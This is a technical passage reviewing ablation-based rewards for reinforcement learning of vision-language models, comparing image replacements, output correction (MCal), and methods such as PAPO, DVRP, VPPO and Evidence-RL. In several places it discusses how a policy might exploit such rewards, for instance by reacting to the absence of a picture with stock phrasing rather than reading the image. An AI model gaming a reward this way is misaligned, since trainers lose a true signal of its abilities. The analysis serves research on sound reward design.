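Filling the gaps with plausible words led to low accuracy, although it should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues interpret low accuracy as a sign that the input is strange to the model, but a plausible word can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning. If a generator replaces "superb" with "dull" in a review, the classifier may label the new sentence correctly and no longer match the original label. Accuracy alone can't show whether an input is strange to the model or is familiar but has a different meaning.

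To fix this, they trained models on ablated text as well as full text. Each example appeared twice in its training batch with the same label, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This raised accuracy on ablated text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on full text fell by an average of only 0.7 points. Unlike ROAR, the method examines the same model that performs the task.

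Training on ablated text also made large drops harder to find. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers searched at random for the tokens whose removal lowered the model's confidence the most. The removals they found lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 points in models trained on ablated text. Hase and colleagues attribute this to confidence being easier to push to an extreme when inputs are unfamiliar. Anything that optimizes a support drop, including reinforcement learning, might exploit this.

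If the trainer shows the policy black pictures together with correct answers, the policy learns to give each answer the probability that the question alone justifies. That removes much of the artifact from the support drop, but it also gives the policy practice at answering without looking at the picture, which the reward is supposed to discourage. The trainer could instead train a separate copy to score ablated inputs, but the drop would then compare two different models, which is also the limitation of ROAR.

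### Removing more makes the image stranger

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement affects which attribution method scores best. They ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a test called Deletion. It overwrites pixels in the order that a method ranks them and adds up the classifier's output after every step, so a lower total is better. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

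They prove that the same thing happens in a linear model, whose output is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. If a ranking puts a feature in position i, that feature stays overwritten for d − i + 1 steps. When the replacement is zero, each of those steps lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value. The total is therefore

constant − Σ (d − i + 1) × (weight × value of the feature in position i).

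Making this as small as possible requires removing the features with the largest weight × value first. Occlusion and integrated gradients both rank features in that order, so they are optimal when the replacement is zero.

Now suppose the test adds uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead. The noise averages ½, so the expected total is

constant + Σ (d − i + 1) × ½ × (weight of the feature in position i).

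The best order no longer depends on the features' values, only on their weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best method is saliency, which ranks features by weight, largest first. Their proof appears to have a sign error, because noise that raises a feature with a positive weight also raises the output. The feature with the smallest weight should go first. Their main point still holds, since the best order for the same model depends on whether features are replaced with zero or noise.

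In the linear toy-car example, a replacement of zero ranks the body first (0.9 against −0.4). Adding noise ranks the tires first, because brightening them by an average of ½ lowers the output by 2, while brightening the body raises it.

A related test, Insertion, starts with an image made only of the replacement and restores pixels in order of rank. It gave more stable rankings for the ResNet-50, but about 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still far from the training data. Picard and colleagues suspect that Insertion favors whichever method makes the image resemble the training data soonest. Rewards that ablate the whole picture may have a similar problem, since they compare the policy's answer with its response to an image that is just as far from the training data.

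They propose that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the image familiar to the model. They measured the remaining information by the average of the classifier's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. They measured strangeness by the distance between the network's internal response to the image and the nearest of its responses to training images. None of the standard replacements did well on both measures. The more information a replacement removed, the stranger the image became.

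Picard and colleagues also gave the classifier images made only of a replacement. The classifier should not favor any class when an image contains no information, but it confidently predicted one for most of the replacements.

A generated fill-in can put the evidence back, as with the toy car's wheels. Picard and colleagues point out that it can even add more. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generator used to replace the dog will fill the space with more snow.

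They instead compute a replacement for each model. An optimizer starts from an image with the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail as natural pictures, then rearranges the detail until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. Only that layer's constant terms then affect the prediction. The resulting images vary greatly between networks, so a replacement that is empty for one may not be empty for another. These images gave a better trade-off between information and strangeness than the standard replacements.

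The method succeeds partly by construction, because an image that produces zeros at the input to the last layer will also produce small logits. It also has no obvious equivalent for a vision-language model, which combines the image with a question and whose preference for "4" has different causes from its preference for "red". And a policy changes during training, so the trainer would have to keep recomputing the image.

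### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the replacement and the model alone and correct the model's outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that a classifier produces for an ablated input and converts them to

Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. It chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction for the ablated input matches the model's own prediction for the full input as well as possible. A classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers, and fitting them in one test took no more than five seconds. The fitting problem is convex, which means that any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall.

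They tested MCal on medical data, with a vision transformer for images, Llama 3.1 8B for multiple-choice questions and a tree-based model called XGBoost for tables. These are the missingness biases they measured:

| Data | No correction | Retrained on ablated inputs | Built-in way to ignore missing inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
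| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| Intensive care records | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except brain MRI, where retraining did better. MCal kept accuracy about the same or improved it. Changing the replacement had no consistent effect. Using the average color instead of black lowered the bias to 0.097 on chest X-rays but raised it to 0.42 on breast tissue.

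Sridhar and colleagues got less encouraging results than Jain and colleagues from built-in methods for ignoring missing inputs. For images, they modified the transformer in the same general way, to ignore the removed patches. This barely reduced the bias on two image datasets and increased it on brain MRI. Deleting patches may therefore help less on specialized images than on everyday photographs, and a trainer shouldn't assume it has removed the bias.

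MCal's advantage over retraining comes partly from an uneven comparison. MCal used a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed, while a single retrained model had to handle all the fractions. With only one correction for all fractions, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, meaning that the ablated outputs still contain the right information and a simple formula can recover it. They caution that this may not hold for every kind of model.

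### Correcting the ablated side of a reward

MCal was designed for attribution, but a trainer could apply it to the second term of the support drop:

s = log p(answer | input) − log p_corrected(answer | ablated input).

MCal pulls the ablated prediction toward the full one, but this doesn't defeat the purpose of a reward that needs the difference between them. The correction uses only the ablated outputs, so it can't restore information that they don't contain.

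Suppose a policy answers "4" for 80% of the toy cars when it sees the photographs, but gives "4" a probability of 0.30 on a black image, whichever photograph the image replaced. Because the black image is the same for every car, the best possible correction raises that probability to 0.80 for all of them. For a car where the policy gives "4" a probability of 0.90 with the photograph, the support drop falls from 1.10 to 0.12, which is the part attributed to lost evidence in the original toy-car example. The corrected value of 0.80 estimates the probability of "4" when the picture is merely missing, which nobody can measure directly.

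The correction would also give a sensible result for a policy that always answers "4" from habit. It would raise the probability of "4" on black images to nearly 1, leaving almost no drop to reward. If the ablated image still shows the wheels, as it might after a weak blur, the corrected drop could be close to zero even for a policy that counts them. The trainer would then need a stronger ablation.

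There are several practical obstacles:

- The number of weights grows with the square of the number of possible answers. With five answer options, MCal needs 30 numbers. Applied to a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, W alone would have 22.5 billion entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn about overfitting in this situation and suggest using only one weight per class. Multiple-choice questions and short lists of answers are a better fit than free text.
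- The correction has to match the ablations used in the reward. One fitted on randomly placed patches may be wrong for patches that always cover the evidence.
- It matches the policy's behavior at one moment, so the trainer must refit it as the policy changes. This is safer when the drop is a scalar reward than when it is a loss term, because a loss term directly changes the ablated outputs that the correction was fitted to.
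- MCal fits the policy's top answers, which can make the corrected probabilities too confident. For a reward, fitting the full probabilities would make more sense.

Even a well-fitted correction removes only errors that follow a pattern in the outputs. If a black patch creates a crossword-like shape in one image, the shape's effect stays in that image's reward. Sridhar and colleagues did not test MCal in training, so using it there is an experiment.

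### Measurements before training

A trainer can check a replacement on the starting policy before any reinforcement learning. This requires several hundred held-out questions with short answers, grouped by type, such as counting wheels or naming colors. The ablated copies should match those in the planned reward in size, shape and masking ratio.

1. Measure the bias. Record the policy's probability for each possible answer with the full and ablated inputs, average the probabilities within each group of questions, and calculate the KL divergence. Report refusals separately. Then cover only areas that don't matter to the question (a simple form of control region). Any large change in the answer is an artifact.
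2. Show the policy images made only of the replacement. Picard and colleagues want equal scores for every class, but a policy also has the question, which can justify a preference. Its answers should roughly match how often each answer is correct for that type of question. Confidence in an answer that is rarely correct means that the replacement is acting as a signal.
3. Measure how much evidence is left. Train one copy of the policy to answer from the ablated images and another to answer from the questions alone. If the copy with images does much better on held-out questions, the ablation left useful information. It doesn't matter here that a retrained copy is a different model, because this measurement is about the input. Picard and colleagues' average logit would be a poor substitute, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves a policy's probabilities unchanged.
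4. Measure the strangeness. For each ablated image, find the distance to the nearest training image in the vision encoder's internal representation. Compare it with the same distance for real images that the trainer has held out.
5. Check for accidents of training. Fine-tune two copies of the policy with different random seeds and compare their support drops. If they agree about full inputs but not about ablated ones, the reward will depend partly on the seed.

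The results for counting wheels might look like this (the numbers are invented). "Strange" means farther from the training images than 95% of real images are.

| Replacement | Bias | Accuracy of the copy trained on ablated images | Accuracy of the copy trained on questions alone | Share of ablated images that are strange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 0.01 | 84% | 60% | 20% |
| Black | 0.37 | 61% | 60% | 100% |
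| Random photo of another toy car | 0.01 | 60% | 60% | 5% |

Light blur fails because the wheels are still visible, and correcting the outputs can't fix that. Black hides the evidence but has a large bias, so the trainer could try correcting the outputs or choose another replacement. Strangeness matters less in itself than the other two measurements, but it's a reason to check the bias and the effect of the random seed more carefully, because the policy has had little training on strange images.

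The photo of another car does well on all three measurements, but it gives the policy a different fact instead of no information. The average over many photos looks unbiased even though each drop depends on which photo the trainer used. Averaging the drop over several photos for each question would reduce that variation but would require more calls to the model.

These results describe the policy before training. Training on an ablation reward can directly or indirectly change how the policy reacts to ablated inputs, so a replacement that introduces little bias at first can introduce more later. The bias measurement needs only ordinary model calls, so the trainer can repeat it on the same questions at every checkpoint.

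## Corrupting the whole image with noise, masked patches or blank frames

The simplest way to compute an ablation reward is to corrupt the whole image, so nobody has to mark where the evidence is. Wang and colleagues do this with black patches in perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO). They also trained policies with several other corruptions, which gives more direct evidence for training a policy than studies of classifiers do.

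They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO and read 200 of its wrong answers on four benchmarks. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for example by attaching a label to the wrong side of a geometric figure. Mistakes in logic or arithmetic were much less common.

### How PAPO widens the gap

Each training step works like this:

1. The policy writes five responses to an image and a question. A rule checks the final answers, and GRPO calculates the advantages as usual.
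2. The trainer makes a corrupted copy of the image by dividing it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and blackening each square with a probability of 0.6.
3. The policy scores the same five responses again, token by token, with the corrupted copy in place of the image. It doesn't write anything new.
4. The update favors responses with high advantages, and it also widens the gap between the two sets of probabilities.

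The objective that training maximizes is roughly

GRPO objective + γ × KL(policy given the image ‖ policy given the masked image),

where γ is a small weight, usually 0.01 or 0.02. Some versions also include an entropy penalty, which keeps both distributions from becoming too spread out, because training can otherwise collapse.

The KL term covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, so it can distinguish the two "4" responses from the toy-car example. Most of the difference should come from the words that first report what is in the picture, because once a response contains "I can see four wheels", the final "4" is likely with either image.

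The term doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a response that misreads the picture can contribute as much as one that reads it correctly. Only the GRPO part of the objective favors the correct reading.

Wang and colleagues estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. If r is a token's probability given the image divided by its probability given the masked copy, the token contributes

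r − log r − 1.

Here log r is the token's support drop. The expression is zero when r is 1 and positive otherwise, so a token adds to the total even if masking made it *more* likely. The term therefore rewards any change in the policy's behavior, including changes unrelated to lost support.

The printed formula also appears to have the ratio upside down, though the mistake may be only in the notation. For responses sampled with the full image, the standard estimator divides the response's probability given the masked image by its probability given the full image. In the toy-car example with a black image, the standard version averages 0.79, which is the correct KL divergence, while the printed version averages 0.92.

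### How much PAPO improves accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 questions on mathematics, science, charts and social topics. They tried PAPO with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that drops the penalty tying the policy to a reference model and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. These are the average accuracies on eight benchmarks, with part of one benchmark counted twice:

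| Starting model and algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |

The largest gain is weak evidence of PAPO's effect, because the 7B DAPO run without it collapsed late in training. With an added entropy penalty, that run reached 62.3%, 0.9 points behind PAPO. With GRPO, dropping the reference penalty raised the 7B model from 58.8% to 61.3%, and adding PAPO then brought it to 61.5%. The 3B model gained more from PAPO in the same comparison, rising from 50.2% to 53.2%.

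Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, also found a small difference on the 7B model. On their own set of eight benchmarks, DAPO with an entropy penalty scored 55.0% and PAPO scored 55.3%.

About 60% of PAPO's average gain over GRPO on the 7B model comes from one benchmark, on counting objects, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. But DAPO reached 90.1% on it without PAPO, so a policy can learn to count these objects without an ablation term.

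The error counts are more direct evidence that the policy reads pictures better. Wang and colleagues found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. Of 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the picture, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly and still misread the picture in 24%.

The extra scoring has a cost. A training step took 19% longer on the 3B model and 42% longer on the 7B model.

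### Noise, random patches and salient patches

Wang and colleagues rejected Gaussian noise after comparing example pictures, without training on it. The content stayed recognizable even under heavy noise, while black patches hid much more of it.

Later measurements support their decision. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before any reinforcement learning, on six mostly mathematical benchmarks. The model's average accuracy was 42.9% with the original images, 42.7% with added noise and 27.5% with masked patches. Noise at that level evidently leaves most of the evidence usable, so a policy rewarded for changing its answer under such noise would mainly learn to react to the noise.

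A training comparison tested two ways of choosing which patches to blacken. One chose them at random. The other used DINOv2, a separately trained vision model, to find the patches that receive the most attention from other patches, and blackened those first. With 60% of the patches masked, random selection gave better results on both the 3B and the 7B model.

It isn't clear why. Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding whole objects makes the policy attend to all objects indiscriminately. But when they measured how widely the trained policies spread their attention over the image, the differences were tiny, and policies trained with random patches generally spread theirs slightly more. The researchers take this as a sign that hiding salient objects makes attention more concentrated, which is hard to reconcile with their first explanation.

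Masking the most salient 60% of an image also probably removes more evidence than masking 60% at random. Salient patches tend to form blocks, and Song and colleagues found that removing a block destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. A fair comparison would match the evidence lost, perhaps by masking fewer salient patches.

### How much of the image to mask

Wang and colleagues also trained the 3B model with four masking ratios. On the benchmarks that they judged to depend most on vision, the average relative improvements over GRPO were:

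| Share of patches blackened | Improvement over GRPO |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 2.7% |
| 100% (a black image) | 2.3% |

Training against a completely black image (100% masking) still beat plain GRPO and did about as well as masking 40%. The average accuracies for 80% and 100% were only 0.3 points apart. The paper gives one result per ratio and no measure of variation across training runs, so the advantage of 60% is suggestive and the order of the other three ratios is uncertain.

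A middle ratio makes sense if 40% leaves too much of the evidence visible. How much a mask leaves visible depends on the size of the evidence. Suppose a wheel of the toy car covers 16 patches. With 60% masking, the chance of hiding all 16 is 0.6 to the 16th power, or about 1 in 3,500. Usually about six patches of the wheel remain visible, which may be enough to recognize it. A small label in a geometry diagram might fit inside one patch, and the same mask would hide it 60% of the time. The ratio that works for ViRL39K, which has many diagrams, may therefore be too low for photographs of large objects.

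### Why a black image might do worse

Wang and colleagues say black images give a weaker result because they encourage the policy to attend to the image "regardless of its content". Suppose the policy learns to begin its responses with "Looking at the picture, I can see". That opening is likely given any photograph but unlikely given a black image, so the KL term rises even though the policy has learned nothing about what the photograph shows. If the corrupted copy still shows part of the scene, the opening raises the KL term less, because it fits both images.

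On this account, the black image signals that there is no picture, and such signals are one of the two main sources of artifacts. The other source, strangeness, explains the result less well. An image with 60% of its patches blackened is also strange, so if strangeness were the main problem, the partly masked images should have caused similar trouble.

A third possibility is that some of the difference comes from the strength of the KL term, not from what the policy attends to. A black image usually changes the policy's probabilities more than a partial mask does, so at the same γ the KL term is larger and influences training more. Wang and colleagues found that performance improves as γ rises to 0.02 and collapses at 0.04 on the 3B model, and that training against black images collapses sooner. This explanation would apply if they kept γ the same for every masking ratio, as the published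 scores suggest.

A few more training runs would help to separate these explanations:

- Adjust γ for each corruption so that the KL term starts out equally large. If black images then do as well as partial masks, the strength of the term was the problem.
- Use a uniform gray image instead of a black one. It is just as empty, so it should do equally badly if the policy is reacting to the absence of a picture.
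- Use an unrelated photograph. It hides the evidence completely but still looks like a normal picture, so the policy can't widen the gap just by detecting whether a picture is there. As before, the trainer would need to average over several photographs.

### Text questions with a noise image attached

A policy trained to rely on images might pay attention to irrelevant ones. To check for this, Wang and colleagues attached an image of random noise to each question in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult text-only questions.

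| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 23.2% | 39.3% | 40.7% |
| 7B | 31.6% | 50.8% | 50.6% |

PAPO did about as well as GRPO, so it doesn't seem to have made the policy more easily distracted by useless images. The test doesn't address artifacts, though, because PAPO trains the policy to behave differently when it sees black patches, and these images contained noise. Attaching black or partly masked images to the same questions would be a better check. An ideal policy would ignore those too, because the text contains everything it needs. If accuracy fell or the responses changed a lot, the policy would have learned to react to the replacement itself.

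### Penalizing changes under mild noise

Gao and colleagues add a second comparison to the masked one. They were motivated by a test of a 7B model that they had trained with GRPO in the normal way, with images. On six benchmarks, the model scored 62.0% with the images, 59.8% with black or white frames, and 58.3% with text alone, which is about 94% of its accuracy with images. They conclude that the model had become a "blind reasoner".

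That conclusion may be too strong, because some of the questions barely need their images. Wang and colleagues rate two of the six benchmarks, Geometry3K and We-Math, as having low or medium dependence on vision, since the text often states the facts needed. But this can't fully explain the result, because accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.1% on a subset of questions from another benchmark, MathVerse, that are meant to require vision.

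Memory could account for some of it. Gao and colleagues print a response in which a policy, given no image, answers a question about a bar chart. They label the numbers in the response as hallucinated, but the policy reported the same numbers when it could see the chart. A guess is unlikely to match that many bars. Either the model had seen the benchmark before, or something went wrong when the researchers used another model to shorten the responses for publication.

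The table of blind tests also lacks a score for the original model without images, so it doesn't show how much of the problem GRPO caused. The DAPO policy scored slightly higher without images (56.3%) than with them (55.8%), but its scores with images match those of Wang and colleagues' collapsed DAPO run on five of the six benchmarks, so it may not represent successful training.

The blind scores affect how to read PAPO's gains, because Wang and colleagues used all six of these benchmarks. If a policy can get most of the answers right without the image, higher accuracy is weak evidence that it uses the image more carefully.

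Gao and colleagues' method, the differential visual reasoning policy (DVRP), scores each response with three versions of the image: the original, a copy with random black patches and a copy with noise. The objective is

GRPO objective + 0.01 × KL(original ‖ masked) − 0.01 × KL(original ‖ noisy) − entropy penalties.

The policy gains by changing its behavior when patches disappear and loses by changing it when the picture is merely noisy. To make the noisy copy, the trainer calculates

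√(1 − β) × image + √β × Gaussian noise,

where β sets the amount of noise. It starts high and falls almost to zero by the end of training.

As an invented example, suppose one policy reacts to anything unusual, with a KL divergence of 0.80 for the masked copy and 0.70 for the noisy one. Another reacts mainly to lost evidence, with divergences of 0.50 and 0.02. PAPO's term would favor the first policy because its masked divergence is larger. DVRP's two terms together would favor the second because the difference between its divergences is larger (0.48 versus 0.10).

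The noisy copy only partly controls for strangeness, because noise and black squares are strange in different ways. A policy could learn to ignore noise and still treat black squares as a signal.

On the 7B model, each of the new terms helped, and the two together helped most:

| Training | Mostly mathematical benchmarks | Medical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 70.4% |
| GRPO with the masking term | 64.0% | 74.3% |
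| GRPO with the noise term | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| Both terms (DVRP) | 65.2% | 76.4% |

The noise term produced at least half the masking term's gain without removing any evidence. Part of the benefit of such methods may therefore come from making the policy more stable, which doesn't require an ablation reward. Gao and colleagues report no blind tests of the DVRP policy, so we can't tell from these scores whether it depends on the images more than the GRPO policy did.

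The best masking ratio differed between the two kinds of question. On the mostly mathematical benchmarks, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 65.2% as the ratio went from 20% to 60%. On the medical benchmarks, it fell from 74.3% to 71.4%. (The first set of scores appears to come from the full method and the second from the masking term alone, so the trends are more informative than the levels.)

Gao and colleagues attribute the medical result to heavy masking destroying small details such as lesions. But the masked copy is meant to destroy that evidence, because a policy that relies on a lesion has no reason to change its answer if the lesion stays visible. The strength of the term is again a possible explanation, since they used the same weight of 0.01 at every ratio. Whatever the cause, a trainer shouldn't reuse a masking ratio on another kind of image without testing it.

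They also compared two kinds of noise for the mild perturbation, using medical images. Their usual noise, at a low setting, gave 73.0%, while ordinary Gaussian noise gave 71.2%. The difference is more likely to come from the amount of noise, or how the formula mixes it with the image, than from the "structure" they credit, because their usual formula also draws independent Gaussian noise for each pixel.

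This comparison concerns noise that should *preserve* the evidence, so it doesn't show how noise would perform as a replacement for it. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included blur in their training comparisons, so a trainer can't use their results to choose between black patches and blur.

### Giving more weight to tokens that depend on the image

PAPO and DVRP apply their KL terms to every token, although most words in a response have little to do with the picture. Huang and colleagues use the same contrast to decide which tokens to learn from. Their method is called visually-perceptive policy optimization (VPPO). For each position in a response, it calculates a dependency score

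S = KL(next-token distribution given the image ‖ next-token distribution given a perturbed image),

with the same question and preceding words on both sides. *Evidence-RL* describes this measure as attention-based, but the definition involves only the policy's output probabilities.

Huang and colleagues calculated these scores for a 7B model on the vision-dependent part of MathVerse. Most tokens scored near zero, and the few with very high scores were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives.

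VPPO uses the scores in two ways. First, it calculates the policy update from only the highest-scoring 40% of tokens in each response. Second, it multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that grows with the response's average score, starting at 0.9 for the response with the lowest average in the training batch.

In both uses, the policy still learns from correct and incorrect answers, and the contrast only determines how much it learns from each token and response. Neither use directly rewards a larger score, so training pushes the policy less toward exaggerating its reaction to the corrupted image than PAPO does.

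The factor has an odd effect on wrong answers. Take the earlier group of five responses, in which each correct one had an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If the factor is 1.1 for a response that depends heavily on the image and 0.9 for one that doesn't, the advantages become:

| Response | Depends on the image | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.90 | +0.74 |
| Wrong | −1.34 | −1.10 |

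When the policy uses the image, a correct answer gets a larger reward, as intended, but a wrong answer also gets a larger penalty. A trainer who wants to encourage use of the image could apply the factor only to positive advantages.

VPPO raised average accuracy over DAPO from 55.0% to 57.5% on the 7B model and from 63.5% to 64.6% on a 32B model. Selecting tokens accounted for most of the 7B improvement, reaching 57.1% by itself, while adjusting the advantages alone reached 56.3%.

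Huang and colleagues compared their selection method with two others. Training on a random 40% of tokens gave 54.8%, slightly below DAPO, and training on the tokens about which the policy was most uncertain gave at most 56.0%. So the dependency scores identify tokens that are worth learning from, and the gain doesn't come simply from using fewer tokens.

Ranking tokens also removes artifacts that raise every score in a response by the same amount, because the top 40% stay the same. It doesn't remove artifacts that affect particular words. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, words such as "Since" and "Therefore" score high. They interpret this as the policy tracking the structure of a proof, but a damaged image might also change how the policy phrases things. And because VPPO always keeps 40% of the tokens, it labels some as "visual" even in a response that made no use of the picture.

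*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) presents a closely related method, perception-grounded policy optimization (PGPO). It also measures each token's dependence on the image as the KL divergence between the policy's next-token distributions with and without the visual input. PGPO uses this measure to assign credit within a response instead of rewarding every token equally. The paper says the measure "uniquely isolates the causal intervention of the visual modality". This goes too far, because a policy can also react to the way an image is missing, as Asadi and colleagues' models did.

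### What a whole-image contrast cannot locate

Comparing an image with a corrupted copy can show that a response depended on the image, but not which part of the image mattered. A policy that recognizes the toy car's body and gives the usual number of wheels can have the same drop in support as a policy that counts the wheels.

Scoring individual tokens doesn't solve this. It can show that the word "four" depended on the image, but that is true of both policies.

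Random masks give some information about which part of an image the policy used. If "4" becomes less likely whenever a mask covers the wheels but stays likely when it covers the body, the policy probably used the wheels. LIME relies on the same idea, but it needs many masks for each image. PAPO uses only the total change under a mask, without tracking which patches were covered. Repeating the scoring with dozens of masks would make training much slower, since even one extra pass slows it noticeably. Ablating a single region needs far fewer passes, but the trainer has to know which region to ablate.

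## Removing one image region and comparing it with control regions

*Evidence-RL* takes its regions from existing labels in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn boxes around common objects. For a question about a dog, the trainer overwrites the dog's box and measures the support drop. It then does the same with three control boxes of the same area, one at a time, to estimate how much support would drop if it overwrote a part of the picture that has little to do with the question.

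A policy that reacts to any damage will show similar drops for all four boxes, so comparing the drops cancels out much of that effect. The drop should be larger for the dog's box if the policy uses the dog.

### From an object box to a reward

The trainer scores each response as follows:

1. The vision encoder processes the whole picture and merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. The trainer works out which tokens the object's box covers.
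2. It overwrites them with the mean of the neighboring tokens outside the box and measures the support drop for the final answer, s_ev.
3. It does the same for three control boxes, placed at random where they barely overlap the object's box.
4. It combines the four drops into a margin,

   m = tanh((s_ev − mean of the control drops) / (standard deviation of the control drops + ε)),

   where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
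5. It calculates the reward,

   correctness × g(m) + 0.10 × m, with g(m) = ½(1 + tanh(m/0.20)).

The gate g(m) is 0.5 when the evidence drop equals the average control drop. It approaches 1 as the margin m rises above zero and 0 as m falls below zero. A wrong answer scores close to zero for correctness, so even a large margin can earn it at most 0.10.

The paper compares two correct answers of "4". The one based on habit has a gate of 0.18 and a reward of 0.11, while the one based on the picture has a gate of 1.00 and a reward of 0.78.

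The method normally scores only the final answer. A variant that scored the whole chain of reasoning led the policy to shorten its reasoning to a few words.

### What three controls can and cannot tell

Suppose overwriting the evidence lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.5. Here is what a fully correct answer would earn with two invented sets of controls:

| Control drops | Mean | Standard deviation | Margin | Gate | Reward |
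|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.2, 2.4, 2.0 | 1.53 | 1.17 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

In the second row, one supposedly irrelevant region matters almost as much as the evidence, yet the reward is only 3% lower. The gate is steep, rising from 0.05 at a margin of −0.3 to 0.95 at 0.3, so its value depends mostly on whether the evidence drop is above or below the average control drop.

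Three values also give a poor estimate of the spread. If control drops follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is less than a third of the true value about 10% of the time, and more than 1.5 times the true value another 10%. When the estimate is too small, a trivial difference can produce a margin near 1.

If the "evidence" box is no different from the controls, so that all four drops come from the same normal distribution, the gate would be above 0.88 in 44% of cases and below 0.12 in another 44%, which is close to a coin toss. When all the responses to a question share the same controls, the gate tends to come out the same way for each of them, and GRPO cancels much of the effect. When the trainer draws new controls for every response, the noise directly affects the ranking, and two responses with the same answer could get different rewards by chance.

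In one of the paper's main diagnostics, 90% of groups on counting questions contained responses with the same answer but different rewards. *Evidence-RL* attributes this to differences in evidence use. Chance could also contribute, as could the correctness score, because it is a weighted sum of two scores that the trainer calculates from log-probabilities. In one of the paper's tables, correctness alone gives varying rewards in 100% of groups, but elsewhere the paper puts that figure at about 5%.

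More controls would improve the estimate of the standard deviation. With ten, the estimate would fall between 0.68 and 1.28 times the true value in 80% of cases. But each control requires another scoring pass, and the method already needs five per response (one with the full picture and four with overwritten boxes), or 160 for a group of 32 responses. Pooling the spread over many pictures would take less compute.

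### Mean, zero or noise

The paper compares three replacements for the overwritten tokens: the mean of the neighbors, zeros and Gaussian noise. It reports an AUC for each, which is the chance that a measure ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of another. Here the two kinds are presumably evidence regions and control regions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers took the measurement in two ways, apparently at the last token of the prompt and at the first token of the answer:

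| Measured at | Mean | Zero | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| First token of the answer | 0.659 | 0.622 | 0.627 |
| Average | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.629 |

The mean comes first both times, but its average lead over zero is only 0.028. Moving the measurement from one token to the other changes the result for zero by more than that (0.039) and reverses the order of zero and noise. In another of the paper's tables, the result for noise ranges from 0.575 to 0.711 depending on how the score is computed.

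The paper gives no sample size or error bars for this comparison. With 500 regions of each kind, an AUC near 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.017, so the lead over the zero replacement could easily be chance unless the sample was large. Using the same regions for all three replacements would make the comparison somewhat more precise. The comparison also uses a different measure from the reward: the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two whole output distributions, rather than the support drop for one answer.

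*Evidence-RL* also reports that masking the whole image at random gave a result above the baseline in 49.0% of cases, and treats this as below chance. That figure is a rate, not an AUC, so it can't be compared directly with the other three. It also doesn't show that whole-image masking makes a bad reward, because a whole-image mask isn't designed to distinguish one region from another.

Most importantly, *Evidence-RL* reports training runs only with the mean as the replacement, so its comparison of the three replacements doesn't show whether the choice among them affects the finished policy.

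### Separating the signal from the artifact

The paper explains the mean's advantage with a short derivation. It splits the tokens in the evidence region into two parts,

h = b + e,

where e is the evidence and b is everything else, such as the general brightness and texture of the scene. An ideal replacement would remove e and leave b alone. The mean of the neighbors is roughly b, with some error δ. Zero removes b as well as e. The paper treats noise as b plus a random error ξ.

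Let J be the sensitivity of the answer's log-probability to small changes in these tokens. To a first approximation, the support drops are:

| Replacement | Support drop | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | J·e − J·δ | −J·δ |
| Zero | J·e + J·b | J·b |
| Noise | J·e − J·ξ | −J·ξ |

All three drops contain J·e, the part that comes from the evidence. If neighboring tokens resemble the region's own background, δ is much smaller than b, so the mean should have the smallest artifact.

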